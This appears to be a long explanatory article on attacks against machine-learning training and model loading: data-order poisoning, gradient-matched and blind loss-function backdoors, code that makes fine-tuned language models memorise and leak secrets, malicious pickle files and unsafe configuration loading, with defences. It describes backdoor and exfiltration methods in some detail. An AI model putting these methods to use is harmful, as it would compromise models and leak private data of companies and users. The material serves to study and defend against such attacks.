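The attack's effect depends heavily on what the attacker sorts. *Reordering* changes the sequence of batches but leaves each batch intact. *Reshuffling* sorts individual examples and cuts new batches from the sorted list, so one batch may hold the 32 easiest photos and another the 32 hardest. *Replacing* can repeat some examples and omit others.

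Shumailov and colleagues tested the first two on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of tiny photos in 10 and 100 classes, and on AGNews, a set of news items labelled by topic. The table gives accuracy on test data, with the range over the four ways of sorting.

| Dataset | Normal training | Reordering | Reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.51% | 78.18–79.65% | 26.13–31.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.56% | 51.48–54.04% | 18.00–31.38% |
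| AGNews | 90.87% | 90.35–91.80% | 56.54–89.23% |

Reshuffling does more damage on the photo tasks than the table suggests, because the table reports each run's best epoch. That was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only observing the data. In nearly all later epochs the image models did no better than guessing. Reshuffling hurts more because a batch of 32 random photos resembles the whole collection fairly well, while a batch of 32 photos chosen for their high loss does not.

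The reordering result is weaker than the main experiment suggests. In that experiment, the attacker reused the batches collected in the first epoch, with the same random crops and rotations. When the attacker collected fresh batches every epoch, reordering lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most about one point, to between 89.38% and 90.29%. Most of the original drop of 11 or 12 points probably came from the model memorising the repeated batches, not from their order. That would also explain why accuracy barely changed on AGNews, a text task without crops or rotations. Reshuffling still did severe damage with fresh batches, reducing CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 10.55% and 35.17%.

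An attacker can also reduce a model's accuracy by reordering the data in just one epoch. In one test, Shumailov and colleagues sorted whole batches from low loss to high in the tenth epoch and left the data in random order for the rest of the run. This left the model about 3% less accurate at epoch 100.

It is easy to notice when a model's accuracy falls to the level of guessing, so a patient attacker may prefer to harm one group of people and leave average accuracy alone. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, worked with a small network that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000. They trained finished models for one more epoch on all the same examples, but in a chosen order. The last batches contained three low-earning women for each high-earning one, and the surplus examples went at the start.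 This widened the gap in error rates between men and women with little loss of overall accuracy, even in models trained with two standard methods for reducing bias. As in the toy calculation, the latest batches had the most influence.

### Backdoors from genuine photos

Replacing batches allows an attacker to plant a backdoor without showing the model any trigger. The attacker first makes a doctored batch in private, by adding the trigger to some photos and giving them the label the attacker wants. The attacker then computes the gradient that this batch would produce and looks for a batch of genuine photos with nearly the same gradient, that is, one that minimises

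‖∇L(doctored batch) − ∇L(genuine batch)‖².

Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random batches and used the one whose gradient was closest to that of a set of doctored photos. The model then changes almost as if it had trained on the doctored photos, though every photo it saw was real and correctly labeled. The loss function is also unchanged, so checking the training code for an altered loss would not reveal the attack.

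In a test of this attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a flag-like pattern as the trigger, an attacker who could read the model's gradients got the wanted answer on 91% of triggered photos. Ordinary poisoning with doctored photos reached 99%, and an unattacked model gave that answer 10% of the time. An attacker with only a surrogate model reached 68%. Accuracy on normal photos stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

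The 91% and 68% figures are each the best of three batch sizes. With a surrogate, the other two sizes gave 56% and 49%. Results also varied widely with the attacker's target class, with standard deviations of 13 points for the 91% figure and 19 for the 68% figure. A second trigger, nine white lines, reached at most 34% with access to the model and 18% without. On a text classifier, a string of 50 commas worked on 69% of inputs at a batch size of 32 and 5% at 128. The flag pattern is conspicuous, so a moderator who saw a triggered photo would probably notice it.

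Unlike pure reordering, this attack repeats some photos and omits others, so a log of how often each photo reached the model would reveal it.

### What happens in larger models

The 2021 results come from single runs on small benchmarks. Shumailov and colleagues put the usual variation in test accuracy at 1 to 3 points for images and up to 15 for text. They also found that the attack needs a large enough step size. Their main CIFAR-10 runs used 0.1 with Adam, a common optimiser whose usual default step size is 0.001.

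Nobody appears to have published a test of the attack on a language model of current size, and the nearest studies address other questions. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three linguistic orders in Pythia, a family of open research models, and finds that differences in training stability narrow as the models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) varies the position of poisoned documents, but its attacker changes the data rather than only reordering it. In *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider repeated retraining in different orders computationally infeasible, so they estimate the effect of order with a first- and second-order expansion of Adam's updates.

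The narrowing gap in Pythia is mildly reassuring, but those orders were meant to help training. A better reason to doubt that the attack would work on large language models is that they often see most of their data only about once. An attacker who spent the first epoch collecting examples would have no second epoch to attack, and would instead have to read ahead in storage and score the text before the model reached it. Fine-tuning, which may pass several times over a small dataset, fits the original attack better.

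### Fixing the order and checking it later

The company can choose one random permutation before training and check afterwards that the model followed it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, the *d*'s are the training examples, ∘ joins fingerprints end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that lets the trainer run more than one experiment. A public generator turns *s* into the initial weights and the order of the examples. Anyone with the fingerprints can repeat the calculation, and changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated order.

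The auditor must still find out whether the model was trained on the data in that order. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just been trained on, and that this advantage then fades. The auditor checks that each saved copy of the weights fits the examples scheduled just before it better than other examples. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the auditor needed 1% of the examples, and the checks took about 1.3% as much computation as training.

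This check identifies which stretch of training an example belonged to, but not its position within that stretch. The GPT-2 run saved its weights every 1,000 steps, so an attacker could rearrange 1,000 batches at a time, including the influential last ones. To catch that, the auditor has to rerun the stretch in the prescribed order and compare the resulting weights, allowing for small differences between machines.

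Rerunning a random sample of stretches of training takes less computation than rerunning everything. If an attacker has tampered with a share *s* of the stretches, *k* random checks hit at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. If a tenth are affected, 20 checks have an 88% chance of hitting one and 44 have a 99% chance. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle and tested on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights.

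However, their trainer records the order at the end of each epoch and the verifier reruns the steps in that order, so the rerun would match even if an attacker had sorted the examples. Their separate statistical check might flag the sorting, but they tested it on flipped gradients, false labels and invented runs, not on reordering. To prevent this attack, the order has to come from a seed that the attacker did not choose. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has a mode in which a published seed fully determines the sampler's choices.

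A company that trusts whoever trains its model but worries about tampering on its own disks can use a simpler check. It can hash each example just before the forward pass, after the prefetch code has run, and confirm that the examples arrive in the order set by the permutation. The check takes some extra computation and fails only if the attacker also controls the training process.

### Attacks on the random numbers

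The order of the training examples is only as unpredictable as the random number generator that shuffles them. Prabhu and colleagues found that PyTorch, a widely used framework, normally takes the generator's seed from the operating system's pool of unpredictable events, but uses the clock on 32-bit Windows. Keras, another framework, uses a fixed text string by default. Anyone who knows the seed can compute the initial weights and the order of the batches. Knowing the seed doesn't let them change the order, but someone who supplies a few of the training photos could work out which ones the model will train on last.

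An attacker can also corrupt the random number generator itself. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked the default generator of NumPy, the numerical library, by changing one bit in every 64. They targeted randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input to certify that no small change can flip the answer. The tampering made the certified margin wrong by a factor of up to 81, and NIST's standard randomness tests, at their default settings, did not detect it. Dahiya and colleagues did not try the method on batch order. They also recount a precedent from cryptography, in which the US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a backdoor and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products.

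Prabhu and colleagues offer a partial fix called RNGGuard, which replaces PyTorch's random functions with safely seeded versions. In their test, it lengthened an epoch of ordinary training from 15 to 22 seconds. A mode that also tests the random numbers during training took 132 seconds per epoch. Neither mode protects against a disk or prefetch program that rearranges examples after the generator has run.

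Checking the finished model may not reveal tampering either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest training service can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with access to the weights and data. The proof covers two simple kinds of model and concerns the random values that training starts from, not the order of the data.

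The proposed remedies secure the source of the randomness. The customer can supply the random numbers, the service can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. Each remedy also requires the service to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, which takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The remedies work only if the customer already knows which algorithm to run, and many customers hire a training service because they lack that knowledge.

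## Training code that changes what a model learns

The photo service depends on whoever wrote its loss function, even if the photos are genuine and nobody has tampered with their order. An attacker who edits that function can train the model toward a goal of their own as well as the company's.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by changing only the training code. The paper calls the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees it run. The attacker knows the task, the likely model designs and the general kind of data. Knowing the kind of data helps the attacker choose a trigger, since white pixels do not work as one in Arctic photos. The attacker doesn't see the training photos, the step size, the logs or the finished weights, and has no control over the optimiser.

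Earlier backdoor attacks needed more access than attacks through training code do. The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) points out that many organisations train on their own data and machines, which outsiders cannot reach. Those organisations still run code that outsiders wrote.

### How the added code makes its own examples

The altered function computes the normal loss for each batch, and then does the same for a doctored copy of the batch. Suppose the attacker wants the site to publish any photo with a small white square in one corner. The function copies the batch, draws the square on each copy, changes every label to "allow" and computes a second loss from the copies. It then returns a weighted sum of the two:

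ℓ = α₀ ℓ_main + α₁ ℓ_backdoor

Here ℓ_main is the normal loss, ℓ_backdoor is the loss on the doctored copies, and the coefficients α₀ and α₁ set how much each counts. The paper also allows a third term, meant to hide the backdoor from detection tools. The rest of the training code still receives one number and updates the weights as usual.

The doctored copies exist only in the process's memory, for one training step, so an audit of the photo archive will find nothing wrong. Rerunning part of the training and comparing the weights can expose a tampered order, but it won't expose this attack if the auditor uses the same loss code, because the rerun will reproduce the backdoor.

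### How the attack picks its coefficients

The two losses conflict. For a banned photo with a white square, the company's goal is "block" and the attacker's is "allow". If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its normal job and someone may investigate. An attacker who ran the training could try several settings and keep the best, but a blind attacker gets one attempt, with a model and data they have never seen. Coefficients that suit one stage of training also may not suit another, because the gradients keep changing.

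Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solve this with an existing method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which chooses new coefficients while the model trains. It computes the gradient of each loss separately and looks for the weighted average of the two gradients that has the smallest length:

minimise ‖α₀ ∇ℓ_main + α₁ ∇ℓ_backdoor‖² subject to α₀ + α₁ = 1 and α₀, α₁ ≥ 0

In a model with two weights, the gradient of the main loss at some step might be (1, 0) and the gradient of the backdoor loss (0, 2). Their weighted average is (α₀, 2α₁), and because α₀ + α₁ = 1, its squared length is α₀² + 4(1 − α₀)². This is smallest at α₀ = 0.8, which leaves α₁ = 0.2 and gives a combined gradient of (0.8, 0.4).

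With a step size of 0.1, the optimiser moves the weights by (−0.08, −0.04). The main loss changes by about 1 × (−0.08) = −0.08, and the backdoor loss by about 2 × (−0.04) = −0.08. Both tasks improve by the same amount, although the backdoor's gradient was twice as long.

Fixed coefficients would also have worked in that example because the gradients didn't oppose each other, but they can fail when the gradients do. Suppose the backdoor gradient is (−2, 1) and the main gradient is still (1, 0). Equal coefficients of 0.5 give (−0.5, 0.5), and a step of 0.1 then raises the main loss by about 0.05. The algorithm instead picks 0.7 for the main gradient and 0.3 for the backdoor gradient, which gives (0.1, 0.3). The same step then lowers both losses by about 0.01, though the backdoor loss falls more slowly than with equal coefficients. If the shortest weighted average of the two gradients has a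 length of zero, no small step improves both losses.

The measured advantage is smaller than this reasoning might suggest. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared the algorithm with fixed coefficients on a model that reads two-digit numbers and has two backdoors, one that makes it add the digits and one that makes it multiply them. Accuracy on the normal task was 94.5% with equal fixed coefficients and 96.0% with the algorithm. They report a gap of 3% or more, but the figures in their own table differ by only 1.6 points. The backdoors worked 93% to 94% of the time with fixed coefficients and about 95% with the algorithm. An attacker who guessed good coefficients could do fairly well without the algorithm, which mostly removes the need for a lucky guess.

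### What the backdoored models did

Besides the model that reads numbers, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked models for three other tasks. One model classified images from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and the attack was meant to make it answer "hen" when an image contained a trigger. The other two counted the faces in a photo and judged whether a film review is positive. The table gives each model's accuracy without the attack and then with it.

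| Normal task | Trigger | Accuracy on the normal task | Attacker's intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Pattern of 9 pixels | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

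The trigger is a physical toy, so an attacker can put it in front of a camera without editing the image file. During training, the malicious code drew green and yellow rectangles on the photos to represent the toy. The researchers then took test photos at a zoo, but they don't report how many.

The face-counting backdoor can switch the model from counting people to identifying them. The model has five possible outputs, from "1" to "5 or more". When one particular pixel is dark, four of those outputs each stand for a chosen person, and the fifth means that none of them is present. Someone who can see only the published attendance figures could then learn which of the four chosen people was in the room.

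This attack also needs more information about the training data than the others, because the malicious code has to know who appears in each photo to compute the backdoor loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the code could read the names from the photos' metadata or run its own face classifier. But many photo collections lack such metadata, and a reviewer would be unlikely to miss a second classifier inside a loss function.

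In the attack on the review classifier, the malicious code added the name of Ed Wood, a film director famous for bad films, to training reviews and marked them positive. Afterwards the model rated scathing reviews as positive if they mentioned him, so the attack worked without anyone tampering with the model's input. Without the backdoor, the model already rated 53% of the reviews with his name as positive, so the attack changed the answer in a little under half of the cases. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a similar backdoor could target software that screens résumés or flags abusive comments.

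They also tried three existing types of backdoor defence on the ImageNet model. None stopped or exposed the attack, and accuracy on the normal task fell by at most 0.9 points. A company that trains on its own trusted photos would have little reason to use these defences, because they are designed for untrusted data or an untrusted trainer.

### What the attack adds to training time

An ordinary training step makes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. For each batch it tampers with, the altered code adds another forward pass and two backward passes, so attacking every batch would slow training noticeably and use more memory.

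The attacker can reduce the added computation by having the code reuse its coefficients instead of computing them at each step, which removes the extra backward passes. The code can also wait until the loss has nearly stopped falling. In the full ImageNet run of 90 epochs, it started late, when the loss dropped below 2. On the review classifier, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked 10% of the batches and doctored half of the examples in each. Accuracy on normal reviews ranged from 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack.

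They chart the added time and memory but don't give percentages. They consider slow training a poor warning sign unless the company knows how long the run should take with its hardware and batch size. A company that retrains the same model every night knows this and could reasonably investigate a sudden slowdown.

### Why tests miss a wrong loss

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, the three most popular code repositories built on the PyTorch framework. All three contain several loss functions for different tasks, and thousands of people keep their own modified copies. The repositories' tests checked only the shape of the loss (how its numbers were arranged), not whether the numbers were correct. The researchers wrote a change to transformers that adds the backdoor, and it passed all the project's unit tests (small automatic checks on individual functions).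 They concluded that manual code review was the only defence in place.

An innocent mistake in the same library shows how long a wrong loss can remain in code. To save memory, training code often splits a large batch into pieces and adds up their gradients, which should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. Hugging Face, which maintains transformers, explains in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) that the library averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. It should have divided the total loss by the total number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

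Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. The correct average loss per token is 110 ÷ 100 = 1.1. The library instead took the averages of the two pieces, 2.0 and 1.0, and averaged those to get 1.5, so each token in the short piece counted nine times as much as one in the long piece. In *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, called the problem universal in language model training.

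Hugging Face says the error had been in transformers "for some time", and that it shipped a fix within 24 hours of learning about it. Someone discovered the error by comparing two training runs that should have matched. Nobody was trying to hide it, and the people affected included specialists who look at loss curves every day. A deliberate error designed to keep accuracy normal would probably go unnoticed for at least as long.

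The episode also suggests a simple test, in which a company computes the loss on a small fixed batch with a few lines of its own code and compares it with the loss the library returns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that randomness in graphics processors makes exact comparison difficult, but the test could allow a small tolerance or run on an ordinary processor. The company should repeat the comparison during real training, because malicious code that activates only when the loss is low will do nothing in a short test on an untrained model. Comparing the gradients as well makes the test stricter, because the gradients are used to update the weights.

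### The trusted computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence that checks the computational graph. This is the framework's record of each operation and how its result feeds into the next, which it uses to compute gradients. A backdoored loss changes the graph's shape because it depends on at least two passes through the model, one for the real batch and one for the doctored copies, instead of the usual one.

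In their scheme, an expert checks the code, builds the model's graph from it, then signs the graph and publishes it with the model. At every training step, the company's software compares the graph behind the current loss with the signed one and stops if they differ. Checking only a sample of steps could miss an attack, because the backdoor can take hold even if the code attacks only some batches. Counting the loss functions in the graph isn't enough, since malicious code can do the same arithmetic without calling a standard loss function.

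The prototype lets a user display and compare graphs, and the paper shows that the graphs of a normal and a backdoored ImageNet model differ visibly. It doesn't report how often the check raises false alarms or how much it slows training. Someone would also have to sign a new graph after each legitimate change to the model, which might be tolerable for a standard image classifier but tedious for a research team that changes its design daily.

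The defence assumes that the attacker can alter only the loss code, not the signed graph. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz give reasons to doubt this in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*. Most people write training code in Python, where all the libraries in a program share memory and any of them can replace another's functions and variables while the program runs. A corrupted library could therefore interfere with the optimiser or with the program that compares the graphs. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify a Python program's loaded code against a trusted copy at run time, and recommend inspecting the source of every dependency beforehand. The graph check is still useful against the attack it was designed for, in which someone secretly adds a few lines to a loss function.

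### Model code that memorises secrets

Malicious training code can also steal data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a client who runs a provider's training code on a secure platform that the provider cannot see into. The code could add training examples, add a term to the loss or adjust the finished weights so that the model memorises private data and still passes the client's accuracy tests. The provider then recovers the data from the model.

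Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. The attacker publishes a pretrained model along with the code that defines its structure, which some models need to load. A company downloads both and fine-tunes the model on private records that contain passwords, phone numbers or card numbers. The company writes its own training scripts, prepares its own data and keeps the training machine offline. After the company puts the tuned model into service, the attacker sends the model questions like any other user and sees only the text of its replies.

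While the company trains the model, the added code looks for strings that resemble secrets. It pairs each one with an artificial question that the attacker can reconstruct later, and adds a check value that lets the attacker tell a real secret from one the model made up. It then trains the model on these pairs alongside its intended task.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion weights, and three sets of training data: programming exercises, medical questions and office emails. Public datasets have mostly had real secrets removed, so the researchers planted synthetic ones, from about 170 in the programming data to about 850 in the emails. These secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens, matching the natural share of private data in the emails. The default fine-tuning method was LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small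 set of additional ones.

An attack counted as successful only if the model returned the secret exactly, with the correct check value. The attack recovered 98.4% of the secrets from the programming data, 99.1% from the emails and 100% from the medical data. An earlier method, which relies on corrupted weights instead of code, recovered none. The tuned models scored 1.0% to 2.9% lower on their normal tasks than models tuned with code without the attack. On three other open models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, the attack recovered between 98.8% and 100% of the secrets.

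The share of secrets recovered falls quickly when there are more of them to learn. On the medical data, when secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, the attack recovered 67% of them from the 3-billion-weight model and 85% from an 8-billion-weight one. At 0.82%, it recovered 17% and 47%. Larger models can hold more, so the risk probably grows with model size, although Li and colleagues tested nothing larger than 8 billion weights.

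The researchers measured the search for real secrets separately from their experiments with planted ones, which are easier to study. On real emails not used to develop the search rules, the code found 98.9% of the sensitive strings, and about 88% of the passages it picked out contained one. The researchers didn't attempt the entire theft on real secrets.

Training offline doesn't prevent the theft because the malicious code writes the secrets into the model's weights, so they never have to cross the network during training. The company then moves the weights off the isolated machine and makes the model available to the public, and the attacker collects the secrets from its ordinary replies. Training offline is still worth doing because it stops programs that try to send the secrets out directly.

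### How realistic the attackers are

Both attacks require the victim to run the attacker's code. The blind attacker might get theirs into a library that the victim uses. Gao and colleagues count 305 direct and indirect dependencies for the transformers library, compared with 14 for requests, a common package for fetching web pages. They also used language models to sort the public discussions of the 50 most popular machine-learning projects on GitHub. About 1.4% of PyTorch's discussions and 3.1% of those for transformers touched on supply-chain safeguards, though a manual check found that about a fifth of the flagged discussions were irrelevant. The shares were similar for 50 popular Linux projects, so machine-learning developers don't seem unusually careless, but they do have more dependencies to worry about.

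The attacker in the secrets study has to persuade a company to choose a particular model. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code that comes with the model, so a request to run such code looks normal. The other conditions are more restrictive, because the company must leave secrets in its training data and then let the attacker query the tuned model. A company that tunes a model on internal emails will often restrict it to its own staff, and the attacker would then need an accomplice or a stolen account.

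An insider already has the access needed to change training code. In 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of its models. ByteDance confirmed the interference but called the rumoured damage of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*).

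According to 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, the former intern admits to using a program that froze or stopped another intern's jobs about five times, but denies touching anyone else's work. Five former colleagues allege that he also reversed the optimiser so that the model moved towards larger errors, doubled the size of each step while the logs showed normal values, and tied the shuffling of the data to the clock so that nobody could reproduce the faults. A court found that he had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan of the 8 million that ByteDance had demanded. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that ByteDance has appealed.

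If the colleagues are right, altered training code went unexplained for months at a company with plenty of expertise. The sabotage they describe made models train badly, so engineers looked for a cause. A model with a backdoor performs well, which gives engineers no reason to investigate.

### Inspections that would find the added code

Li and colleagues tested their attack against existing code scanners, AI code reviewers and backdoor detectors, and none of them identified it. They acknowledge that the malicious logic remains in the source code, where a person who traces the training data from one function to the next may find it. A reviewer could start by comparing the code with the official code for the same type of model, if there is one. Every difference needs an explanation, and code that defines a model's structure has no obvious reason to store training examples or create new ones.

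They suggest two measurements during training that common frameworks don't yet monitor. One is the size of the weight changes in each layer, which may differ when the model is learning a second task. The other is the shape of the computational graph, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also use as evidence. Neither study measured how reliably these signs would expose the theft of secrets. The attack also lengthened training by 13.8%, which a company could notice if it had a run without the attack to compare with.

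Differentially private training limits what a model can learn from any one example by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise. In Li and colleagues' tests it cut recovery of the secrets to zero, but the model lost more than half of what it had gained from fine-tuning. Malicious code inside the training process could also switch the protection off. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that a milder version didn't stop their backdoor, which still worked 99% of the time. Such methods suppress rare examples, but the altered loss function puts the attacker's goal into every batch.

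Cleaning the data before training is probably the most worthwhile defence against the theft of secrets, because a model cannot memorise a password it never sees. Li and colleagues' search rules found nearly all such strings in real emails by simple pattern matching, so a company could run a similar filter, though it would also lose some harmless text. But filters can miss sensitive information. The researchers cite Canadian regulators who found some in data used to tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

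The company can also monitor the model once it is in service. Li and colleagues estimate that collecting about 850 secrets would take roughly 880 similarly structured queries. Rate limits would slow the attacker down, and the company could spot the repeated, oddly formatted questions in its logs before the attacker had finished.

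## Loading a saved model

Instead of training its classifier from scratch, the photo service can download a model that somebody else trained on millions of pictures and fine-tune it on its own archive, which takes far less computation. The largest source is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. The code that Li and colleagues hid in such a model stole data while the victim trained it, but a downloaded model can also do damage earlier, when someone opens it.

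A published model usually consists of several files. The largest holds the weights. A configuration file, often named config.json, lists settings such as the number of layers, which the loading program needs to arrange the weights correctly. Some models also include Python code. An attacker may be able to run commands on the user's machine through any of these files.

### A pickle file is a list of instructions

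Most machine-learning programs are in Python, and Python's built-in tool for saving objects is a module called pickle. A model in memory is a complicated object, with layers that contain arrays of weights, and each array has its own shape and type of number. Pickle saves a short program that rebuilds the object, and a small interpreter inside Python runs that program when someone opens the file. For a simple photo classifier, the instructions might be:

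1. Import the function that reads an array of weights.
2. Put the function's arguments, such as the array's location and shape, on a stack (a pile of temporary values).
3. Call the function with those arguments and put the result on the stack.
4. Create an empty model object and attach the array to it.
5. Stop, and hand the finished object to the program that opened the file.

The third instruction calls whatever function the first one imported, and the ordinary interpreter accepts any function that Python can find on the machine, including one that passes commands to the operating system. An attacker can write a file that imports that function, supplies a command, and then rebuilds a working model, so the user notices nothing. Pickle deliberately allows this flexibility so that programmers can define how to rebuild unusual objects. Some training and serving systems also use pickle for messages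 between machines, which exposes them to the same attack from anyone who can reach them over the network.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a safer loader, traces public warnings about pickle back to 2011. It cites researchers who found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the machine. One cited study found that the rate of malicious uploads had grown fivefold in a year.

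Kellas and colleagues measured how much people still use pickle in Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which people publish models) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They took ten measurements between January 2023 and March 2025, during which the number of such repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661. In the last measurement, about 44.9% of the repositories contained a pickle model. Those repositories had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, over 400 million of them from repositories that offered only pickle. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle.

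The 2.1 billion figure probably overstates how often people open pickle files. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered the same model in safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022 to store weights without instructions, and the figures don't show which file people loaded. The remaining 400 million is a more cautious estimate. Most developers of large language models now release them in safetensors, as with Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. But Kellas and colleagues found that people who fine-tune these models and republish them sometimes add a pickle file containing the training settings.

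### Python code that comes with a model

A configuration file can describe a model built from standard layers. If the model uses a new kind of layer, the user also needs the code for that layer. Hugging Face's transformers library can download and run this code, but only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option. The code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user runs.

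In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (January 2026), Siddiq, Romel and colleagues measured how common such code is on five sites that host models. They listed the files in every repository and counted a repository if it had the tag "custom_code" or contained a file with a name that loading programs look for, such as hubconf.py or anything beginning with "modeling_". For OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they counted every repository.

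| Site | Share with custom code | Number of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 of 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 of 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 of 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | all 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | all 16 |

The total is 46,097 repositories, but the number of different models is probably smaller because OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from other sites in 2024, so some models may appear twice. Filenames also don't prove that a model needs its custom code to load. However, the low share on Hugging Face understates how often users encounter the request, because custom code is far more common among the popular models that Li and colleagues counted.

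Siddiq and colleagues then looked for dangerous code. Many repositories contain old scripts that nobody runs, so the researchers started with the files that the loading program opens first and followed every function call. This left 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files. On Hugging Face, the code checker Bandit flagged 7.7% of the repositories, but 78% of its findings were "assert" statements, a harmless matter of style. A second checker, Semgrep, flagged 4.6%, and about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialisation. A model can therefore store its weights in a safe format and still open a pickle file through its custom code.

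A search for known malware patterns flagged 7% of the repositories on Hugging Face, but 83% of the matches were for a signature that identifies a file format for 3D drawings. The study shows how many publishers could run code on a user's machine, but gives little evidence that many of them do.

The five sites protect users unevenly. As of October 2025, Hugging Face scanned every upload automatically, and the maintainers of OpenMMLab reviewed each contribution by hand. The other three sites documented no scanning, and none of the five ran custom code in a proper sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach). Siddiq and colleagues examined more than 600 online discussions and found that some users believed trust_remote_code only allowed a program to load descriptive data.

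A company that needs such a model can have someone read the code and then pin the revision, so that it always loads that exact version. Pinning protects the company if an attacker later takes over the publisher's account and changes the files. It doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious, and some developers in the discussions confused pinning a version with trusting it.

### Configuration files that name the code to run

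Research models often have too many settings for a plain list, so many libraries use Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. Its "instantiate" function creates an object using the class name and arguments given in a configuration file. The photo service could use it to try a different resizer by editing one line.

The security company Palo Alto Networks found that three libraries passed settings from downloaded models straight to this Hydra function. They were NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, which supports models that forecast trends, and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and a Swiss university. The developers expected the settings to name their own classes, but the function accepts anything Python can call. An attacker could therefore edit the settings to name a function that runs code, and that code would run as soon as someone loaded the model.

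Uni2TS and FlexTok read weights only from safetensors files, so users had reason to think loading a model was safe. The flaw was in the code that read the model's settings, which came from a config.json file beside the weights or, in FlexTok's case, from the metadata inside the safetensors file. NeMo had contained the flaw since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face use its format.

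Palo Alto Networks reported the flaws to the developers in April 2025 and published its findings in January 2026. The FlexTok researchers fixed their code in June 2025, Salesforce did so on 31 July (CVE-2026-22584), and NVIDIA fixed the flaw in NeMo 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304). By December 2025, Palo Alto Networks had found no attacks that used any of the three flaws. It also counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way.

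Hydra's developers responded with a warning in the documentation and a block-list, which refuses the names of functions known to be dangerous. As of January 2026 they had not released the block-list. The block-list is also easy to get around, because one function can have several names. If a harmless library imports Python's operating-system module, the dangerous functions in that module also become available under a name that begins with the library's name.

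NeMo's fix first checks that the name starts with an approved package, then imports the object and checks where it comes from. A function that has a NeMo name but belongs to the operating-system module passes the first check and fails the second.

### A Transformers flaw that ignored the user's refusal

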